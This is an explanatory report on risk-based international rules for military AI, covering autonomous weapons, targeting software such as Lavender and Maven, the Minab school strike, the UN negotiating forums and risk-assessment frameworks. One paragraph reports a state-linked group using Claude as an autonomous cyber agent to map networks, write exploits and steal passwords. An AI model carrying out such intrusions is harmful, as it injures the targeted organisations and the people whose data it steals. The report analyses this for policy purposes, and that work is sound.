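# Risk-based international rules for AI in cyber operations and armed conflict

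## Background: military AI, cyber operations, the law of war and the negotiating forums

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, guide weapons, move supplies, and attack or defend computer networks. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether some of these uses need new international rules, but have agreed on few binding ones. One proposal, risk-based regulation, is to estimate how likely each use is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then prohibit, restrict or permit the use accordingly. The alternatives are a treaty that prohibits certain weapons, reliance on existing law, and separate rules for cyber operations, meaning actions through computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or defend systems.

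### Three uses of AI in conflict

Much military AI is not used for targeting. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists logistics, maintenance and training among the main applications. The debate over rules concerns a smaller group of uses. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, singles out autonomous weapon systems, decision-support systems and AI in cyber operations.

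An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. A match triggers the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that the person who switched the weapon on cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The usual example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The definition does not require AI, and it covers landmines but not a drone that flies itself to an area and then waits for a person to choose the target.

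Diplomats have argued over nearly every word of that definition because it determines which weapons any future rules would cover. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on these weapons, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), uses the phrase "identify, select, and engage". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three verbs because they feared that looser wording would include weapons such as guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could narrow the talks too far. The three verbs were still under discussion at the group's last session in September 2026, when its chair put a further understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript,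 he explained that the definition concerns what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. Israel's Lavender is a well-known example. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that, according to intelligence officers, Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, retelling a *Guardian* report in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, says that Israel and the United States have carried out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and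 Iran with AI-based targeting systems.

In principle, decision-support software is clearly distinct from an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. The distinction is weaker in practice if the approval takes 20 seconds. The ICRC lists over-reliance on the software's output among the main dangers of decision support.

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of a cyber operation with little or no human direction. In November 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The model mapped networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with human operators stepping in at a few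 decision points. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

### The basic rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. The rule of distinction allows parties to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

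Each of these calls for judgement about a particular place and moment. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a lawful target during that use, but is a civilian object again afterwards. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, since soldiers who are trying to surrender or who lie wounded are protected from attack.

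Someone using an ordinary weapon judges whether it is lawful to attack a known target, but someone using an autonomous weapon must make that judgement earlier, before the targets are known. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" then begins when the weapon is activated or when it selects something to strike. The ICRC argues for activation, because only humans can make the legal assessment and activation is their last chance to do so. On this view, a commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. That is feasible for a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine, but far harder for one meant to hit utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, since fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape.

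The ICRC wants a new treaty, and not all states accept its reading of existing treaties. Most states in the 2025 talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", meaning human involvement that varies with the circumstances of use, but they disagreed about whether the law requires it. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan said existing law implicitly requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance on how to comply but not a legal requirement in itself.

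### Legal review under Article 36

States are supposed to identify unlawful weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the party studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. In practice, military lawyers examine the design, test results and intended use, with help from engineers and doctors where needed. They may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions.

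Each state conducts these legal reviews itself. It has no duty to publish the results, and no international body checks its work. Several important military powers, including the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, have never joined the Protocol, although the United States conducts reviews under its own policy. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that each state would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the group's report according to its own obligations, and that Türkiye did not accept the wording as settled customary law.

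AI makes weapons harder to review because a review depends on predicting the weapon's behavior. The ICRC warns that neither the reviewer nor the later user may be able to predict how an opaque system will behave, and that a system that keeps learning after activation may apply force in ways nobody foresaw. Lawyers have also not settled when decision-support software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" and so needs a review at all.

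### When a cyber operation is an attack

The rules above mostly regulate "attacks", which Article 49 of the same Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers judge a cyber operation by its effects, because computer code is not violent in itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, treats an operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Remotely opening a dam's floodgates would qualify, but copying a ministry's files would not.

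States disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack under the law of war. In one such operation, on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russian military intelligence wiped the memory of tens of thousands of satellite modems. Ukrainian users lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The ICRC regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, and France took a similar view in 2019, even for a temporary loss of function. Israel stated in 2020 that loss of function alone is not enough. Under this narrower reading, a belligerent could disable much civilian infrastructure without having to weigh proportionality.

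That dispute arises only in armed conflict, and most cyber operations take place outside one. An armed conflict exists between states when one resorts to armed force against another. Within a state, it requires fighting of some intensity against an organised armed group. Spying, theft, extortion and brief outages ordinarily reach neither threshold. The campaign that Anthropic reported is typical. The agent was stealing information in peacetime, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions did not apply, however autonomous it was. Such cases fall under domestic criminal law, general rules of international law such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and voluntary UN norms. Rules based only on humanitarian law would therefore not cover most of what cyber agents do.

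### What "risk-based" means

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose one flaw in a weapon would kill ten people once in a hundred missions, and another would kill a thousand people once in ten thousand missions. Both flaws would cause an average of 0.1 deaths per mission, but few governments would treat them alike. A government's risk tolerance is how much risk it would accept for an expected military benefit.

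Regulation is risk-based when its strictness rises with the assessed risk of a use. The best-known model is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in which EU legislators adopted the same definition of risk and sorted uses of AI into tiers:

- a few prohibited practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation
- high-risk uses, for example in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, for which providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess conformity with the rules
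- uses that carry a duty of openness, so that people know they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic image
- everything else, on which the Act places few or no special duties

European legislators did most of the sorting by risk in advance, largely according to purpose, so nobody calculates a score for each product. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, while software that ranks films is not. For weapons, the CCW expert group settled on capability and left purpose out, so the European method would have to be changed before it could be applied to them.

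Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Products that also have civilian uses are still covered. In the preamble, the legislators explained that defence policy belongs to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, which leaves the matter to the international forums.

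### The forums and their decision rules

| Forum | Subject | Membership | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its Group of Governmental Experts | Lethal autonomous weapon systems | 128 states parties; other states and organisations may observe | Consensus |
| UN General Assembly, First Committee | Disarmament and international security, including autonomous weapons and military AI | All 193 UN member states | Majority vote; resolutions do not bind states |
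| UN cyber process: a working group until 2025, now the Global Mechanism | State behaviour in the use of information and communications technology | All UN member states | Consensus |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | Military AI in general | No fixed membership; states attend with companies and researchers | Each state decides whether to endorse a non-binding text |

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, but decision-support systems fall outside the group's mandate. The General Assembly took up military AI as a subject of its own only in 2024, with a resolution that UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* describes as its first on the topic. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the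 military domain* (2025) followed from that resolution and gathers states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. The REAIM summits, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, also helped widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons.

No negotiating forum is obviously responsible for AI agents that carry out cyber operations. The former Canadian diplomat Paul Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security* that the UN's cyber working group adopted a final report by consensus in July 2025, after four years of work, and agreed to set up a permanent successor. The successor reports to the First Committee. The working group's text contains little about AI. The summary by IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, mentions the security of AI systems and their training data, which is a separate issue from AI that carries out intrusions.

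Under consensus, the chair may declare a text adopted only if no party objects. This rule covered every stage of the autonomous weapons talks. Under the 2024–26 mandate, which Stop Killer Robots reproduced in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, the expert group had to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The parties then needed consensus again to decide what the group should do next. A state that is satisfied with the status quo loses nothing if talks fail, so it can demand concessions at each stage, and the others must grant them or end the talks without a text.

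At the September 2026 session, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), an advocacy group's account. References to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability were removed from the final report. By the same account, 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, favoured negotiating a binding instrument. The consensus rule prevented them from starting negotiations, and in November the parties instead extended the talks for two more years.

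The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so a few opponents cannot block it. In December 2025, as Bruun and colleagues record, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Russia, the United States and Israel among the six. The resolution did not oblige these opponents to do anything. A majority can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But no state has to join such a treaty, and many governments put up with the consensus rule mainly because it keeps the states that build the weapons in the negotiations.

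## How AI becomes a weapon, and why states find it hard to hold back

While diplomats argued over definitions, armed forces kept adding AI to how they find and strike targets. They get it from defence firms that build it to order, from the companies that make ordinary chatbots, and from engineers who install small recognition programs on cheap drones. A rule written for one of these sources can easily miss the others.

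### Where the technology comes from

Purpose-built systems have the longest history. By the late 1980s Israel had the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into. The Harpy homed in on radar signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes such early models as predictable because they did only simple tracking. Newer weapons use machine learning, so engineers train the software on examples and cannot fully explain how it reaches a result. The paper lists 14 deployed systems from seven countries, including Russia's Lancet munition and Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, though the list also includes surveillance drones and planning software.

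Commercial developers supply foundation models, general-purpose systems such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT that customers can adapt to many tasks. Few states have the money, data and staff to train one. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that smaller states can license one instead. It also mentions that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

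The cheap drones need far less computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia circuit boards roughly 14 times less powerful than one of the company's high-end data-centre chips. Gupta and Reddie conclude that limits on advanced chips do not prevent this use of AI. They would define AI weaponisation by a system's intended use or existing capabilities, however little computing power went into it.

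### Maven in the war on Iran

The best-documented case so far is American. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, the first contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System is now decision-support software for much of the targeting process. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes roughly this sequence:

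1. The software puts feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East, CENTCOM, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. The software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike, using time, distance and fuel.
4. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

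In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's main targeting cell, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

Palantir later connected Claude to the system so that officers could query the data in ordinary language. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave coordinates for each and ranked them by importance.

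The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had increased the number of targets the system could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. If she is right, the software can supply targets much faster than US forces struck them, and the people who check the targets are more likely to be the bottleneck.

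What those people did is much less clear. In March the CENTCOM commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using AI and said that humans always make the final decision to strike (Sandboxx, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance in the war (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026).

One strike has given outsiders a closer view. On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. But officials described them to Bloomberg, and other outlets relayed the account.

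The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to that database. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir said that this was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence of a fault in its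 software. It has since added a tool that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause of the strike than AI. Human error doesn't rule out a role for AI, however. The stale database entry was a human failure, and it could have led to the same strike without any AI. But Maven shortened the time in which someone might have caught the mistake, and it gave some staff a reason to think that catching it was no longer their job. There is no indication in the reporting that software alone determined that the school would be attacked. A rule requiring human approval of every strike would probably not have saved the children, because by CENTCOM's account a human did approve this one.

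Supporters of these systems can point to lives saved on their own side. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that threat warnings which once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now take two or three seconds. The evidence that AI spares civilians is thinner. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. It also describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected this claim. The number of strikes Maven assisted in those years is still classified, so outsiders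 cannot tell whether it reduced or increased civilian harm overall.

### Drones in Ukraine, target lists in Gaza

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, so a drone is more useful if it can stay on its target after the pilot loses contact. Russia's widely used Lancet drone reportedly has this kind of AI targeting. Autonomy works less well for finding targets in the first place. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) says automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His firm and the other Ukrainian makers Livingstone interviewed say they leave the final decision to strike to a person.

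Those are manufacturers' statements about their own products, and outsiders can hardly check them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same munition may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the strike and one in which the software carries it out. Wreckage would not normally show which mode the crew had chosen, so it is uncertain how often either army lets a drone finish an attack without approval.

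For Gaza, there is more testimony about the people involved, but it comes from anonymous officers and Israel disputes it. Besides Lavender, the Israeli military used a system named Gospel, which proposed buildings and other structures as targets. The officers who described Lavender to *+972 Magazine* also said the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly listed about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it reportedly marked, and a reviewer with 20 seconds for each person could do little to find the errors.

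### What the suppliers' terms restrain

Companies developed most of the language models that armed forces now use, so those companies have a say in how soldiers use them. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only such model authorised for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

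The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "any lawful use". It argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, and government lawyers later added that Anthropic's restrictions could disable systems mid-operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) concedes that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objects that today's models are too unreliable to run them.

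Just before the Iran campaign, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. US forces still kept using Claude in the war because they had no replacement ready.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge found one designation "illegal and baseless" (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, which the majority held does not require a bad motive. According to a law firm's note, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from some researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said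 a potential operation would break its terms. Amodei had written in February that the company never objected to particular operations. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat a developer's safety restriction as a security risk in itself, whatever the reason for it.

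Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements for its classified networks with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds Oracle as an eighth. The terms vary:

- OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". The company also lists red lines, including no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that its models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, and that it operates its own filters to detect violations.
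- Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose", according to The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.
- One company, which a source did not name, obtained language on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports.

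These terms restrain less than the dispute over them might suggest. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons did not cover target lists in Iran, because a person formally approves each strike. Fortune reported a further ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, but Amodei's statement mentions no such limit, and such a ban would be hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven. The terms are also difficult to enforce. Google employees warned their chief executive that harmful uses of classified systems could happen without their knowledge. The military is also pushing against such limits, and sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

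The larger weakness is competition. A company that refuses to supply AI for a particular use gives up the contract, and a rival may well take it. The use goes ahead unless all capable suppliers refuse together. States face a similar problem with one another.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both may end up worse off. The table below gives a simple version with two states, A and B, each of which must choose without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

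| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state A expects state B to hold back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by deploying, so it deploys. If A expects B to deploy, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying, so it still deploys. Deploying is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore deploy and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, since each would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

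If deploying alone were worth only 2 instead of 4, A would do better to restrain whenever it expected B to restrain. It would still deploy if it expected B to, to avoid ending up with 0. Two states in that position need reassurance about each other's plans, whereas states facing the original table need a penalty for deploying. Any penalty worth more than 1 would be enough, since deploying would then bring less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 0 against an armed one.

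The result also changes if the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose both restrain until one catches the other cheating, after which both deploy permanently. A cheat gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But if cheating goes unnoticed for five years, the cheat gains 1 in each of those years, and restraint is better only if a state values each year's result at least 80 per cent as much as the previous year's. Targeting software is easy to hide inside a command system, so the second calculation may be more realistic.

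The Iran war offers a rough test of how much a state gains by deploying alone, since the United States had an AI-assisted targeting system on a scale that no army had used before. Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. By July, though, he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. One war against a weaker opponent cannot show how large the advantage is in general, and speed might decide a war between equals, but this war suggests that the payoff of 4 for deploying alone is partly a matter of belief. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments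 that are unsure what AI weapons can do to overestimate them, because they would rather waste money than fall behind. Governments that overestimate the advantage face the same dilemma as they would if it were real.

### Is it an arms race?

Rising military spending on AI fits the arms race that many people describe, but it does not by itself show that each side is arming because the other is. The Belfer Center group cites an estimate that this spending doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Some military AI programs have other causes. The Pentagon began Maven because it had more video than its analysts could review, and Ukraine puts autonomy on drones because it is fighting a war under heavy jamming. Neither effort would stop if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrain themselves. Gupta and Reddie also note that in December 2025 the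 US government approved exports of high-end AI chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, which a pure arms race would not predict.

Critics of the race description also point out that armed forces buy slowly. In April 2025 congressional auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework for its plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. They also found duplicated work and restrictive data rules. Maven is now a core part of that plan. Replacing Claude proved slow because each new model needs a lot of work before it can run on classified systems. But this objection holds better for ships and aircraft than for software. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it now has about 80,000.

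Unreliability is a better reason to expect caution. Pentagon figures published in 2024, which Livingstone cites, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and at under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since then, but they still tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained and tested in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that its makers have tested only in temperate Europe and that performs poorly in the tropics. No commander wants such a weapon near friendly troops. Yet the US military used Maven in its largest air campaign in years with no newer public figures to show that it had become reliable, so poor accuracy evidently does not prevent deployment when a person is there to approve the results.

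States also have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. The Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI in 2020, one of which requires a means of switching a system off, and Britain and India have published similar ones. China has endorsed safety and control in more general terms. Such commitments are easy to make in peacetime, but governments can abandon them when in a hurry, as the cuts to the civilian-harm teams before Minab suggest. A government suffers directly if a weapon turns on its own soldiers or starts a war it did not want, but foreign civilians suffer most of the harm from a wrong entry on a target list. Self-interest will therefore probably lead states to test whether a weapon obeys its operators, but it gives them much less reason to check whether a building on the target list has become a school.

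## The case for regulating by risk: how the risk of a military AI system would be assessed

Supporters of risk-based regulation argue that the balance of good and harm from military AI depends on where and how armed forces use it. A weapon that endangers almost nobody over an empty desert may be very dangerous over a city. Either a ban or a general permission would treat both uses alike, so supporters want states to assess each use by a shared method and apply stricter rules where the risk is higher. A shared method might also require governments to count harm to foreign civilians, which they otherwise have little reason to look for.

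### Levels fixed in advance

One proposal comes from the retired US general who first ran Project Maven, Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*. It has five levels:

1. Weapons with excessive risk, which states should not use and perhaps not even develop. The standard example is AI that replaces human judgement in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
2. High-risk weapons, such as a lethal, fully autonomous weapon that carries everything it needs to choose a target.
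3. Medium-risk weapons, which would normally include all purely defensive autonomous systems.
4. Critical decision-support systems, such as a generative model that helps to plan attacks.
5. Non-critical decision-support systems, for example in personnel or finance.

An Indian general, R.S. Panwar, drew up the original version, and officers, diplomats and lawyers from several countries revised it in unofficial talks. Shanahan would also consider whether a weapon's effects are reversible, how much it does without human involvement and whether it works as part of a swarm. He thinks a global ban on autonomous weapons is highly unlikely and offers the levels as voluntary self-regulation, which might later lead states to agree on terms and methods.

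Shanahan and others who favour this approach also consider what is lost by refusing useful technology. Shanahan repeats a colleague's argument that because the law aims to limit suffering in war, it may imply a duty to use AI where it helps. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for firm limits on attacks against civilians, but expects responsible governments to use autonomous weapons to intercept threats, protect their own troops and strike military targets more precisely.

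Fixed levels are easy to apply, but they can put a system at the wrong level. Maven would probably be placed at level 4, where Shanahan says the tolerance for risk might be higher than for weapons. Yet US forces used Maven to prepare targets in the campaign in which they hit the school in Minab. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced in June, would sort autonomous weapons into two levels by the danger to human life "should the system fail to act as designed". An assessment of malfunctions alone would have missed the danger at Minab if Maven worked as designed and the fault lay in the out-of-date record.

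### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

A more detailed method would assess a particular weapon in a particular setting. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues developed it in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, partly in response to the ICRC's call for a ban on unpredictable weapons. They point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. They also think a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do only negligible harm.

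They adapted their method from climate research, where assessors likewise have to deal with many causes that affect one another. The UN's climate panel had treated risk as the product of a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, added the response, because measures against a danger can create dangers of their own. Crops grown for fuel to cut emissions, for instance, can displace food crops. Applied to autonomous weapons, the four determinants are:

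- **Hazard:** whatever could cause the harm. This includes how much the weapon does without a person, how well it recognises targets, whether it keeps learning, the size of its warhead, and how far and how long it flies.
- **Exposure:** the people and things within its reach, such as civilians, friendly troops, bridges, power plants, groundwater and data systems.
- **Vulnerability:** whatever makes those people and things easier to harm. Civilians may have no warning or no means of leaving, and some depend on medical devices that an attack could disrupt. Soldiers may be badly trained or trust the weapon too much.
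- **Response:** measures that reduce the risk, from geographic limits, time limits and remote shutdown to outside audits and rules on liability.

Each determinant has several components, called drivers, which can interact in three ways. Drivers aggregate when they add to the risk independently, as when a poor camera and a careless crew each contribute some chance of a wrong strike. They compound when their combination changes the danger. For example, a long flight gives the situation on the ground more time to change, and jamming stops the operator from reacting. They cascade when one sets off the next, as when one drone in a swarm misidentifies a car and passes the error to the others.

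Blanchard and colleagues would then look at risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to field it before testing is complete. They also include risks created by regulation. For example, strict rules could block a weapon that would have complied with humanitarian law better than the one it was meant to replace.

### One munition, two places

Assessors use what they have learned about the determinants to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, then look up the combination in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues give this one as an illustration:

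| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Major** | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Serious** | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Moderate** | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| **Light** | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| **Minimal** | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

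Suppose a loitering munition searches for military trucks and mistakes one in every 100 civilian vehicles it detects for a target. An army could send it over open desert or a city. The numbers here are invented.

| | Open desert | City |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Chooses its own target; 1% error per civilian vehicle | The same |
| Exposure | 2 civilian vehicles per flight, few people nearby | 40 civilian vehicles per flight, crowded streets |
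| Vulnerability | Travellers are far from a hospital | Many residents cannot leave; homes and clinics share power lines |
| Response | A geographic limit keeps the weapon away from villages | A geographic limit cannot separate soldiers from residents; buildings may block the shutdown signal |
| Likelihood of a wrong strike per flight | 2% | 33% |
| Severity | Serious | Major |
| Rating | Negligible | High |

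The system correctly ignores each civilian vehicle 99 per cent of the time, so the chance that it ignores all of them is 0.99², or about 98 per cent, for the two in the desert and 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, for the 40 in the city. Blanchard and colleagues expect hazard and response to influence likelihood most, but in this example nearly all of the difference comes from exposure.

The war in Ukraine offers a rough real-life counterpart. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. Civilians are safe from a weapon like that only if none are in the area. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed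 three civilians. Help Net Security, citing The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone towards the area and that its software apparently chose the object to strike. These were different weapons, and it is not known whether the Russian operators cared what the drone hit. A risk assessment is of little use if a government intends to kill civilians, which is a war crime however accurate the weapon.

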